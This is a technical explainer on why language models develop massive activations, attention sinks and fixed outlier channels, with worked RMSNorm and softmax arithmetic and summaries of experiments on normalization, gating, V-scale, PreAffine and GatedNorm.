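Suppose a spike token has 4,096 channels, one at 2,000 and the rest at 1 or −1. The squares add up to 4,004,095, so the root mean square is √(4,004,095 / 4,096), or about 31.3. RMSNorm divides every channel by this number. The spike becomes about 64, and the ordinary channels shrink from ±1 to about ±0.03. Without the spike, the divisor would be 1 and the ordinary channels would not change.

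Before the gains, no channel can exceed the normalized vector's length, which is √d, or 64 here, so the spike is practically at the limit. Making it larger only shrinks the other channels further:

| Spike before normalization | Divisor | Spike afterward | Ordinary channels afterward | Cosine between two such tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | – | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 54 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
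| 500 | 7.9 | 63 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| 2,000 | 31.3 | 64 | 0.03 | 0.999 |
| 12,000 | 188 | 64 | 0.005 | 0.99997 |

The last column compares two tokens that have the same spike in one channel but unrelated values in the other 4,095. With a spike of 2,000, their vectors point in almost exactly the same direction. Real spike tokens usually have several spike channels, but the ratios between those channels are nearly fixed, so their vectors also point in nearly the same direction. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that spike tokens in Llama 2 7B pointed in various directions before the early MLP and had cosine similarities close to 1 with one another after it.

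A block that reads such a token can identify it only from content at 3 percent of its usual strength, if at all. Weights 30 times larger could compensate, but the block applies the same weights to every token, and these would be far too strong for ordinary ones. A gain near zero on the spike channel would remove the spike from the block's input but leave the other channels at 0.03, because RMSNorm applies the gains after dividing.

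The token's content remains in the residual stream at its original size, and later blocks can use it again once the spike is gone. During the spike, the token supplies nearly the same vector in every text, like a learned constant. For this reason, Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe massive activations as "implicit parameters of the model". Attention heads direct attention to this vector when they have little to contribute.

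### Changing the normalization during training

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different normalization to find out whether the spikes depend on pre-norm. They report a training budget of 100 billion tokens, but their listed settings, 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens each, total 10 billion. The sandwich model had an extra RMSNorm on each block's output. In the query-key model, the attention blocks applied input normalization only to the queries and keys, which heads compare to compute attention scores. The sink ratio in the table is the share of heads in which some token in the first half of a 64-token text received more than 30 percent of the attention on average.

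| Normalization | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Sandwich | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Query-key | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |

Sandwich normalization makes spikes harder to build. Unless training raises the gains above 1, a normalized output can't exceed 64 in any channel, so reaching 520 would take at least nine blocks. The model with sandwich normalization still had almost as many attention sinks and slightly better perplexity. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks don't require massive activations and that the two occur together because of pre-norm.

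The query-key model is better evidence for this than the sandwich model. If ordinary channels have size 1, the sandwich model's spike of 520 still cuts them to about 12 percent of that size after normalization, so a weaker version of the same effect could still occur in that model. The query-key model's spike of 92 cuts them only to 57 percent. These figures are rough because the paper doesn't report the size of the ordinary channels in these models.

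Sun, Canziani and colleagues also infer from the query-key result that spikes form mainly because of their effect on queries and keys. But the spikes may be absent for another reason. If heads copy information from an unnormalized vector, a spike reaches their output at full size, and training may avoid spikes because they would damage that output.

Large spikes can form without the quadratic amplifier. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues replaced the MLPs with single linear layers, the largest activation was still 688, and with only attention blocks it was 637. In both cases, the spikes grew gradually over several layers. With a standard MLP without gating, the largest activation was 3,369, close to the pre-norm baseline. So an MLP makes it easy to produce a large spike in one step, but other blocks can also produce one.

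Spikes can also grow much larger than is useful. Without weight decay, the largest activation reached 12,275, while the sink ratio fell to 33.8 percent and perplexity worsened slightly to 10.4. This fits the arithmetic above, where a spike of 2,000 already brings the ordinary channels close to zero.

### Removing parts of the layer where the spike appears

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, studied the layer where the spike first appears in fully trained models. In Qwen3 4B, this is layer 7 across several kinds of task and text lengths from about 10 to more than 1,000 tokens. The RMSNorm before that layer's MLP amplifies the first token much more than the others because its vector's values are concentrated in channels with large gains. The MLP then increases them further.

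Shi and colleagues removed the MLP and the RMSNorm separately. Without the MLP, large activations still appeared in the middle layers but faded in deeper ones. Without the RMSNorm, the spike formed and persisted but was much smaller. They conclude that the MLP creates and sustains the spike and the normalization sets its scale. However, removing the RMSNorm removes both the division and the gains, so the experiment can't show which matters, though their measurements of the first token suggest that the gains do. The large activations that appeared without the MLP also suggest that other layers can start a spike, though not a lasting one.

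The layer's location is less certain in some models. Shi and colleagues put it at layer 6 in Llama 3.1 8B, but Peng and colleagues found that the first token's vector had already grown and settled into a fixed direction after two layers.

Shi and colleagues suspected that such a rigid vector keeps attention from adapting to the text. Their method, WeMask, zeroes some channels of the spike token just before it enters an attention block, choosing the channels with the largest gains. They report consistent improvements, but most of the gains are small:

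- In a fine-tuned Qwen3 4B, masking 10 percent of the channels raised the average of five general tests from 64.4 to 64.9 without further training.
- On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the same model's score rose from 20.3 to at most 22.1 percent.
- In a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, all five scores fell slightly when they applied the mask without training. Three of the five rose when they trained with it.

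The largest improvement was on XSTest, which checks whether a model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous. Masking every channel of the spike token in one layer raised the score from 66.2 to 79.8 percent. Choosing channels by their gains can't explain this result, because the mask covered all of them.

Zeroing the channels with the largest activations, rather than the largest gains, reduced the score on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, from 80.3 to 49.2 percent, which is about chance. A model that develops spikes during training evidently depends on them, although a model trained with different normalization can do without them.

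### Massive activations as gradient regulators

Because each block reads a normalized vector, it isn't obvious why training would produce such large values. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the reason in how gradients flow backward through attention during training. If a later token gives the first token half of its attention in one head, half of the later token's gradient flows back to the vector the head copied from the first token. If 1,000 later tokens do this and their gradients have a part in common, the first token receives 500 times that part.

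Chen, Lin and Yao measured how strongly the gradient concentrates at the first token, both in models they trained and in four open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The gradient at the first token's normalized attention input was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens.

A massive activation counteracts this buildup, because the factor 1/r in RMSNorm's Jacobian also weakens gradients flowing back to earlier layers. In the worked example above, the spike raises the divisor r from 1 to about 31, which weakens the gradient by a factor of about 31.

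If massive activations grow in response to this gradient pressure, reducing the pressure in another way should make them smaller. Chen, Lin and Yao tested this prediction with a method called V-scale. A head copies information from each token in the form of a value vector v, and V-scale multiplies v by

‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C)

where C is a learned constant for each head. This barely changes long value vectors but greatly shrinks short ones, and weakens the gradients that pass through them. Attention sinks usually have short value vectors, so V-scale affects them most.

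In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, V-scale cut the first token's gradient from about 40 times the average to 5.6 times. The massive activations became much smaller, while the attention sinks remained. Both results were similar in a model with 1 billion parameters. V-scale also changes the values the model computes, so Chen, Lin and Yao trained another 0.3-billion-parameter model in which it affected only the gradients. The massive activations shrank in that model too. This is strong evidence that gradients help create massive activations, at least in small Llama-like models.

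*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* adds that the effect depends on the token's whole vector rather than on any one channel. Zeroing large channels one at a time in a 51-million-parameter model left the gradient inversely proportional to the root mean square of the whole vector. Chance seems to determine which channels spike, since three training runs of Pythia 410M that differed only in their random seed had no top-three spike channels in common.

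The gradient account relates a vector's size to how much it weakens a gradient, but doesn't explain why the vector stops growing. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* finds that weight decay limits the growth. The peak size of a spike was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the weight-decay setting, so quadrupling weight decay roughly halved the peak.

### Where the explanations agree and differ

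These studies largely agree that in trained models, an early MLP produces the spike, the residual stream carries it, and normalization makes the token's vector nearly constant. They disagree about whether spikes cause attention sinks or sinks cause spikes.

Shi and colleagues conclude that spikes cause sinks. The query-key and V-scale models are evidence against this as a general rule, since both had sinks without large spikes. Shi and colleagues also found that heads in layer 7 of Qwen3 4B attended strongly to the first token before that layer's MLP created the spike. Chen, Lin and Yao argue the reverse, that sinks produce the gradients that make spikes grow. Both effects could occur in the same model. Sinks could help spikes grow early in training, and heads in the finished model could use the constant vector the spikes create.

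The studies also disagree about whether spikes have a purpose. Sun, Canziani and colleagues regard them as a by-product of pre-norm, because models with small spikes predicted text just as well. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) argues that they are probably functional. Vemula split the residual stream into one part for intermediate work and a protected part from which the model produced its answer. Models with 160 and 290 million parameters still developed spikes in the protected part, in fixed channels of the first token, which would be unexpected if spikes were a side effect of using one stream for both jobs.

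These results are compatible if other parts of the network can serve the same function as spikes. V-scale is one such substitute, since it weakens the gradients directly. Sandwich normalization might be another, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues reported only spike size, sink ratio and perplexity for their models, so it is unclear whether this method also relieves the pressure on the first token's gradients.

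## How attention sinks let heads contribute almost nothing

The weights in an attention head add up to one, so a head can't ignore every token. In most language models, a head with little to add puts most of its weight on an attention sink, usually the first token. The sink adds close to nothing to the head's output, so the output is a small fraction of what it would otherwise be.

### Softmax as a second normalization

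A head scores each token j by comparing the current token's query with token j's key. With scores sⱼ and value vectors vⱼ, softmax attention gives

output = (e^s₁ · v₁ + e^s₂ · v₂ + …) / Z, where Z = e^s₁ + e^s₂ + …

The softmax denominator has a similar effect to the divisor in RMSNorm, since one very large term makes all the others smaller by the same factor. If the ordinary tokens' terms add up to Z, adding a sink with score t multiplies every ordinary token's weight by Z / (Z + e^t).

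Suppose a head's output would have length 10 without a sink, and that a sink with a value vector of length 0.1 takes 90 percent of the attention weight. The ordinary tokens split the remaining 10 percent in the same proportions as before, so they contribute a vector of length 1. The sink adds at most 0.09 to that length, so the output is about a tenth as long as it was without the sink. If the sink's value vector had length 10 instead, the sink would contribute a vector of length 9, and the head's output would still be large.

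The sink needs only a moderately high score to take most of the attention weight. If 100 other tokens each have a score of 0, a score of 6.8 gives the sink 90 percent of the weight, because e^6.8 is about 900 and the other tokens' exponentials sum to 100. With 10,000 such tokens, the sink needs a score of 11.4 for the same share.

A smaller output also does less to weaken the features already in the residual stream at the next normalization layer.

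A head could also produce a near-zero output if the value vectors of several tokens canceled out, but once most of the weight is on one token, the others can't cancel much. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, turn this into a bound. If the sink takes a share 1 − ε of the weight and the output is no longer than δ, the sink's value vector has length at most

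(δ + ε · V) / (1 − ε)

where V is the length of the longest value vector. With 99 percent of the weight on the sink and an output of at most 1 percent of V, the sink's value vector can't be longer than about 2 percent of V.

### How queries find the sink

A spike token has nearly the same normalized vector in every text, so each head computes nearly the same key for it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that these keys typically occupy only one or two of the head's dimensions. A head can therefore learn queries that point toward a fixed target. It can also learn a value matrix that maps this vector to almost zero while still copying information from other tokens.

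In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) report that the first token's residual stream vector in Llama 3 8B was much longer than those of other tokens, but its keys and values were much shorter. They found that the angle between the query and the first token's key accounts for the sink. An attention score is the product of the query's length, the key's length and the cosine of the angle between them, so a key half as long as the others still gets the highest score if its cosine is more than twice theirs.

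A sink can form at positions other than the first. When Gu and colleagues trained small models with the same token always in second or third place, the sink moved to that token. When they gave trained Llama and Mistral models a single token repeated many times, all positions had the same massive activations, and none stood out as a sink.

Every head in a layer receives the same constant vector, but each has its own query and key matrices, so only some become sink heads. Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared a sink head with a non-sink head. In the sink head, the queries of ordinary tokens were closer to the sink's key than to the keys of ordinary tokens, while in the other head they were about equally far from both. The researchers used t-SNE, which flattens vectors into two dimensions and can distort distances, so the comparison is only an illustration.

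The number of sink heads depends heavily on the threshold used to count them. Gu and colleagues counted a head as a sink head if the first token received more than 30 percent of its attention on average, and 99 percent of the heads in Llama 3 8B qualified. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) used a threshold of 80 percent, and 46 percent of the heads in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B qualified.

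### Larger heads form more sinks

If sinks depend on keeping the sink's key apart from ordinary keys, heads with more dimensions should form them more easily. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this by training models with different head dimensions and measuring sinks with the 30 percent threshold. One series of models kept the number of heads at 32, while the other kept the number of heads times their dimension at 4,096.

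| Head dimension | Sink ratio, 32 heads | Perplexity | Sink ratio, fixed total | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.1% | 11.3 | 11.0% | 10.7 |
| 16 | 9.8% | 10.8 | 30.8% | 10.4 |
| 32 | 27.9% | 10.5 | 41.1% | 10.3 |
| 64 | 37.7% | 10.3 | 44.1% | 10.2 |
| 128 | 46.0% | 10.1 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| 256 | – | – | 52.1% | 10.1 |

The number of heads mattered less. At a dimension of 128, going from 8 to 32 heads raised the sink ratio only from 37.1 to 46.0 percent.

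Models with small heads also predict text less well, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that poorly trained models tend to have fewer sinks. Poor training probably explains only part of why models with small heads have fewer sinks. A model trained at half the learning rate had a perplexity of 10.7 and a sink ratio of 31.8 percent. The model with 512 heads of dimension 8 had the same perplexity but a sink ratio of only 11.0 percent.

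### Evidence that sinks switch heads off

The most common explanation of sinks is that they let a head do nothing when it has nothing useful to add. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to an apostrophe when the previous token is one. Otherwise it attends to the beginning-of-sequence token, a special marker at the start of the text. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker has the shortest, so the head changes the residual stream substantially when it attends to the apostrophe and hardly at all when it attends to the marker. Similarly, a head in Llama 2 7B is active on computer code but attends almost entirely to the first token on Wikipedia text.

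*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax attention needs a sink for a task in which the model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. If a head put noticeable weight on ordinary tokens when there is no trigger, its value matrix would have to map those tokens to nearly zero for the head to output zero. But the head uses the same matrix at the trigger, so it couldn't output their average there. The weight must therefore go to the first token, which has no content in this task.

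For a single layer, the theorem requires a sink at every position except the trigger. For several layers, it guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. Ran-Milo also constructs a model that solves the task without a sink by using ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to add up to one.

The same contrast appears in language models. Gu and colleagues replaced the exponential in softmax with a sigmoid, a function that turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. In a small model, 30 percent of heads had a sink when they still divided the results by their sum, but fewer than 1 percent did without the division. In models with 1 billion parameters, replacing softmax with the sigmoid without division reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45.1 to 2.5 percent, while loss rose only slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

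### Giving heads an explicit switch

If sinks switch heads off, models with another way to do so should form fewer of them. Gated attention provides one. It multiplies each head's output y by a gate computed from the current token's normalized vector h:

gated output = sigmoid(W · h) ⊙ y

Here W is a learned matrix and ⊙ means that each channel of y has its own multiplier between 0 and 1. A simpler version uses one multiplier for the whole head. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with several kinds of gate:

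| Gate | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Per channel, from the current vector | 4.5% | 202 |
| Per head, from the current vector | 6.4% | 186 |
| Shared by all heads, from the current vector | 31.2% | 316 |
| Per head, the same for every input | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| From the token's position | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| From the token's embedding | 31.1% | 1,966 |

Perplexity stayed between 10.0 and 10.2 throughout. A gate replaced most sinks only when each head had its own gate and that gate could respond to the context. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that a sink acts as an implicit gate that depends on the input.

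Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, had already found the same pattern in models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token. They measured the average share of attention that goes to the first token, rather than the sink ratio. A separate gate for each channel of each head reduced that share from 46.7 to 4.8 percent, but sharing the gate across heads reduced it only to 30.1 percent. The separate gates averaged 0.116, so they shrank head outputs by roughly as much as the sink in the worked example.

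One variant restricted the gate to values between 0.5 and 1. This gate still depended on the input but could no longer switch a head off, and the first token again received 45.1 percent of the attention. This is some of the best evidence that sinks exist to make outputs small, because the gate's other effects, such as making attention more nonlinear, weren't enough to remove the sink.

### Evidence that sinks limit mixing

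Barbero and colleagues propose that a model needs so many inactive heads to prevent what they call over-mixing. If attention blocks mix tokens too often, the tokens' vectors become alike.

One paper derives an upper bound on how much a small change to one token can affect another token's final vector. The bound multiplies the attention weights along each path from the first token to the second, then adds up the results for all paths. If a sink takes 90 percent of the weight in two successive layers, a path that goes through both attention blocks and avoids the sink has a weight of at most 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. The bound leaves out normalization, and it treats the attention weights as constants even though changing a token can change them.

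This account predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues found both:

- In Llama 3.1, the share of heads above the 80 percent threshold was 46 percent at 8 billion parameters, 73 percent at 70 billion and 78 percent at 405 billion.
- Models with about 120 million parameters had almost no sinks when trained on texts of 128 tokens and many when trained on much longer ones, with similar losses.

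They also changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the model. The change spread much more without the beginning-of-sequence token. But a model always trained with this token may malfunction without it, and the wider spread could be a symptom of that. In one of their own small models, removing the token reduced the sink ratio from 90.8 to 0.05 percent and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

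*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (2026) extends the mixing account to massive activations. According to its analysis, sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, and massive activations limit mixing between those tokens and the sink. In models whose massive activations had been suppressed, removing the sink token's value vector brought the sinks back. This suggests that sinks depend less on massive activations than on the sink token's value vector having little effect on the head's output.

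It is less clear where in the network sinks limit mixing. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano et al., 2026) proposes that models mix broadly in early layers, little in middle layers and selectively in late ones. However, Barbero and colleagues found that the middle layers of Llama 3.1 had the most active heads.

### Evidence that sinks favor nearby context

Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that sink heads give most of their remaining attention to nearby tokens. They suggest that the first token helps these heads ignore distant text when it isn't useful for predicting the next word. To test this, they trained models on predictions at only some positions in the text.

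| Positions used in training | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1% | 5,411 | 12.4 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 46.3% | 4,442 | 10.6 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 7,193 | 10.6 |

Leaving out early positions removed most sinks, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that training on short contexts causes sinks. But if they used 64-token texts here, as in their standard test, they measured the last two models at context lengths at which those models had never learned to predict tokens. The models might still have sinks in longer texts. That would also help explain why the fourth model's spikes are ten times larger than usual, since in the gradient account from the previous section, spikes grow in response to sinks.

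Barbero and colleagues found that longer training texts produce more sinks, which seems to conflict with these results. They changed only the maximum length, so the closest comparison is with the three models above that differ only in maximum length. The sink ratio barely changed across those three, most likely because the shortest maximum length was 256 tokens, rather than the 128 Barbero and colleagues used, and because the models were far larger than theirs.

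The three accounts are compatible. A head that outputs almost nothing also mixes almost nothing, and a head that detects nearby information has to put its attention weight somewhere when there is none to detect. The gating experiments can't distinguish between the accounts, because a gate also limits mixing. There is strong evidence that sinks make a head's output small, but weaker evidence about why models so often need it to be small.

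### Sinks that carry information

Not every sink has a small value vector. Fesser and colleagues found two kinds of sink in DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer. In the early and middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual. In deeper layers, other sinks had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every part of the image. Gating removed the first kind but increased the number of the second.

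The first token in a language model can't broadcast information about a text, because it can't attend to later tokens. At most, it can add a constant vector. A later sink, such as a period, could carry information about the text before it. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work on models that process both images and text, where the sink seems to encode global information.

### Learned sinks in gpt-oss

A model can also have a sink that isn't a token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two open-weight models with this design. OpenAI gave each attention head a learned number b in the denominator of the softmax, so the weight of token j becomes

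e^sⱼ / (e^b + Z)

The share e^b / (e^b + Z) goes to no token. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model discards this share without scaling the other weights back up, so they can add up to much less than one. This avoids the condition behind Ran-Milo's theorem.

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is exactly the same as ordinary softmax attention followed by a gate:

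gate = sigmoid(ln Z − b) = Z / (Z + e^b)

If e^b is nine times Z, the gate is 0.1, as in the worked example. b is fixed after training, but the gate still depends on the input through Z. A head contributes little when no ordinary token has a high score.

The learned sink doesn't seem to fully replace sinks on real tokens. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the first token of gpt-oss 20B still acts as a sink, more strongly in some layers than in others. They suggest that the model still uses massive activations there because the learned sink has no value vector and so can't add a constant to a head's output.

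There may be another reason. Gu and colleagues gave each head of a small model an extra learned key with a value vector fixed at zero. The extra key became a sink in 73 percent of heads, and the first token was no longer a sink in any head. Unlike b, the extra key's score can change with the current token, because it depends on how well the query aligns with the key. When they instead fixed the extra value vector at length 20, the extra key was a sink in only 1.5 percent of heads, and the first token was again a sink in 26 percent.

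According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), Qwen3.5 uses gated attention in its full-attention layers, which make up a quarter of the model's layers. A survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), notes that developers can't add gates to a finished model without retraining it.

### What sinks mean for controlling a model

The amount of attention a sink takes determines how strongly a head's information reaches the output, even though the sink carries almost no information. Suppose a head divides the rest of its attention among ordinary tokens in the same proportions in two texts. If the sink takes 90 percent of the attention in one text and 10 percent in the other, the head copies the same mixture in both, but nine times as strongly in the second.

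Interpretability methods that measure what each token contributes can miss the role of attention sinks. In vision transformers, Fesser and colleagues found that setting the value vectors of near-zero sinks to exactly zero hardly changed the model's final representations, but blocking attention to the same sinks disrupted those representations. The zeroing test alone makes these sinks look irrelevant, but the blocking test shows that they keep other information out.

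A sink's share of the attention weight can also fall when a model processes longer texts. In the example at the start of this section, a sink with a score of 6.8 took 90 percent of the weight against 100 ordinary tokens. The same score would give it only about 8 percent against 10,000 tokens, and the head would be almost fully active. Qiu and colleagues found a possible case of this. Their models with and without gates both scored about 80 at 32,000 tokens on RULER, a test of long-context abilities. After they extended the models to 128,000 tokens without further training, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated model scored 31.7. They suspect that sinks adapt poorly to the change, although they didn't test this separately from the gate's other effects.

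## Fixed outlier channels that turn down all other channels

Massive activations affect only a few tokens, but many language models also have one or more channels that are large for nearly every token in every text. These fixed outlier channels raise the divisor used in normalization, which makes all other channels smaller. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose that this rescaling is the outlier channels' main function. They call such a channel a residual sink because, like an attention sink, it takes up much of a fixed total but adds little to the result.

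### A large channel with a small gain

Suppose a stream has four channels, (1, 1, 1, 0). The squares average 0.75, so RMSNorm divides by the square root of that, 0.87, and the first three channels become about 1.15. If a block then writes 10 into the fourth channel, the divisor rises to 5.07. The first three channels fall to 0.20, and the fourth becomes 1.97.

Without a gain, the fourth channel would now dominate the next block's input. If its gain is 0.004 and the other gains are 1, the block instead gets (0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.008). The small gain nearly removes the fourth channel from the input, but the channel still increases the divisor, which cuts the other three to 17 percent of their former strength.

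The gain in this example comes from a model with 24.6 billion parameters, in which Qiu and colleagues found that channel 304 was large for all tokens. Its gain differed from 1 in every layer and fell as low as 0.004, while most other gains stayed close to 1. The channels with near-zero gains that Srivastava and Kanan found in Llama 2 7B may be another case.

Qiu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the size of the normalized vector. Let r be the outlier's size divided by the length of the whole vector, and let G be the largest gain. If there is a single outlier channel and its gain is at most ε · G, then

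root mean square of the output ≤ G · √((1 − r²) + ε² · r²)

Before the gains are applied, the normalized vector has a root mean square of 1, and the outlier channel accounts for a share r² of its squared length. The gains multiply that share by at most ε²G² and the remaining share by at most G², which gives the bound. In the example, r is 0.985 and the bound is 0.17, compared with 1 when the fourth channel is zero. If the outlier's gain were not limited to a small value (ε = 1), the bound would equal G no matter how large the outlier was.

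An outlier has to be much larger than 10 to matter in a real model. The models that Qiu and colleagues trained have 2,048 channels. If one channel has size 10 and the rest have size 1, the outlier weakens the rest by only about 2 percent. An outlier of 1,000 weakens them by 95.5 percent.

### Why the channel can do more than a smaller gain

If an outlier channel weakened every token's features by the same factor, the model could get the same result with smaller gains. The channel is more useful if its size varies between tokens, because each token then gets its own factor.

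Even an outlier of constant size can keep normalization from removing the length of the rest of the vector, which gains can't do. The outlier makes the divisor nearly constant. Doubling the first three channels of (1, 1, 1, 0) has no effect on the normalized vector, but doubling them in (1, 1, 1, 10) raises their normalized values from 0.20 to 0.38, so the strength of the signal still reaches the next block.

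Real outlier channels may be fairly constant. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) found that the values of ordinary channels scattered around zero, while those of outlier channels appeared to scatter around a nonzero value. The outlier channels had a shifted mean rather than a wider spread, and they emerged early in training.

### Precedents in image generators and BERT

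Researchers had already seen a spike work this way in StyleGAN, an image generator. Most of its images contained a blob that looked like a water droplet. Karras, Laine and colleagues traced the droplets to normalization in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019). StyleGAN represents an image as many grids of values, called feature maps, and normalizes each map separately. A strong spike at one place in a map therefore weakens the rest of that map. They hypothesized that the spikes let the generator control the strength of its signals, which normalization would otherwise erase.

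Removing the normalization made the droplets disappear. The researchers then replaced it with a method that rescales the weights according to the expected size of the signal, which a spike can't change. Image quality on a set of faces stayed about the same. In roughly 0.1 percent of the original model's images, the droplet was missing and the image was badly corrupted, which suggests that later layers depended on the spike.

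Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found in *BERT Busters* that the language model BERT depends heavily on a few channels. BERT-base has two outlier channels among its 768. When they set the LayerNorm gain and bias of these two channels to zero in all 12 layers, 48 weights in total, the model's loss on its training task of filling in missing words rose from 2.30 to 4.53. Zeroing 48 randomly chosen LayerNorm weights raised it only to 2.31. The effect was weaker in GPT-2, where zeroing the most damaging channel raised the loss from 3.0 to 3.2.

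BERT's outlier channels have unusually large gains and biases, while the channel in the 24.6-billion-parameter model has a tiny gain. This is probably because BERT uses post-norm, so its gains act on the stream itself and a large gain creates an outlier. *Outlier Suppression* (2022) likewise found that LayerNorm's gains amplify outliers in such models.

When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed two outlier channels in BERT after fine-tuning, its score on one language task fell by 44 points. Zeroing them before fine-tuning lowered its scores by only about one point on average, so the model could largely adapt to losing them. The experiment doesn't show that the outliers work by raising the normalization divisor, because zeroing a channel also removes the information it carries.

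### Four current models

Qiu and colleagues looked for outliers in four recent models by running the same texts through each and averaging the activations over all layers.

| Model | Massive activations | Fixed outlier channels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | above 1,000 in channels 1806 and 1423 of the first token | yes, including channel 1423 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | yes | yes |
| Qwen3-Next | none prominent; the largest activation is 38.5 | yes, channel 1572 |
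| gpt-oss | none | yes |

Fixed outlier channels don't seem to depend on attention sinks, because they persisted in Qwen3-Next, which has gated attention, and in gpt-oss, which has learned sinks. The evidence from gpt-oss is weaker, because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the first token still acts as a sink in the 20-billion-parameter version.

In *OSC*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also found large values in the same channels across tokens in Qwen3 models. The pattern was weaker in the input to the MLP's second matrix, which doesn't come directly from the residual stream.

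### Clipping the outliers

To test whether models need large activations, Qiu and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens and capped every value in the residual stream. Some models used standard attention and others used gated attention. The gated models are the better test of fixed outlier channels, because gating removes most attention sinks and massive activations. The table also includes PreAffine and GatedNorm, two methods described below.

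| Model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Standard, capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Standard, capped at 100 or 10 | – | training failed |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated, capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.958 |
| Gated, capped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated, with PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated, with GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

Caps did far more harm with standard attention, where they also limited massive activations. In the gated model, a cap of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003, increasing perplexity by about 0.3 percent. The paper lists one loss per setup and no variation between runs, so differences this small could partly be due to chance.

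A cap also doesn't stop the model from raising the divisor in other ways. Twenty channels at 10 raise it about as much as one channel at 45. The model could also shrink its ordinary channels, since an outlier's effect depends only on its size relative to the rest. The small loss in the capped model might therefore mean that the rescaling was unnecessary or that the model did it another way.

Qiu and colleagues also limited outliers indirectly, by replacing the SiLU function in the MLPs with a sigmoid, which can't exceed 1. With standard attention, the largest activation fell from 6,000 to 1,300 and the loss rose by 0.011. They suggest that SiLU usually works better partly because it makes large outliers easier to produce. But with gated attention, the sigmoid did slightly better than SiLU, even though the model still used ordinary RMSNorm. This implies that the sigmoid's disadvantage came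 mainly from attention, so the experiment is weak evidence about fixed outlier channels.

### Moving the outlier into the weights

If the channels are useful only because they raise the divisor, a model should be able to store the large numbers in its weights instead. PreAffine, a method that Qiu and colleagues introduce, multiplies each channel by a learned number aᵢ before RMSNorm:

output = RMSNorm(a ⊙ x)

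The stream x can then have an ordinary value in the outlier channel, because aᵢ makes that value large just before the division. Similarly, the learned sink in gpt-oss moves an attention sink into a weight.

In the 2-billion-parameter model with gated attention, PreAffine reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 640, and the loss improved slightly. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, it reduced the largest activation from 1,960 to 988, and no single channel stood out any longer.

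The learned weights fit the hypothesis well. Training again produced a channel that contributes heavily to the divisor but only weakly to the output. Its multiplier before RMSNorm reached 7.19, which makes its contribution to the squared length about 52 times as large, and its gain after RMSNorm was 0.06.

### GatedNorm

GatedNorm gives the model a direct way to turn channels down after normalization. With h as the output of RMSNorm, it computes

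output = sigmoid(W₂ · SiLU(W₁ · h)) ⊙ h

The matrix W₁ reduces h to a short list of, for instance, 16 numbers, and W₂ turns that list into a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each channel. In the 2-billion-parameter model, this adds 3.7 million parameters, or about 0.2 percent, and makes the model about 5 percent slower.

GatedNorm had the lowest loss in the table above. It also reduced the largest activation from 510 to 110 in a model with linear attention, which has no softmax. That model had no massive activations but still had fixed outlier channels. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, GatedNorm suppressed the outlier channel, and the gain farthest from 1 was 0.73 instead of 0.004.

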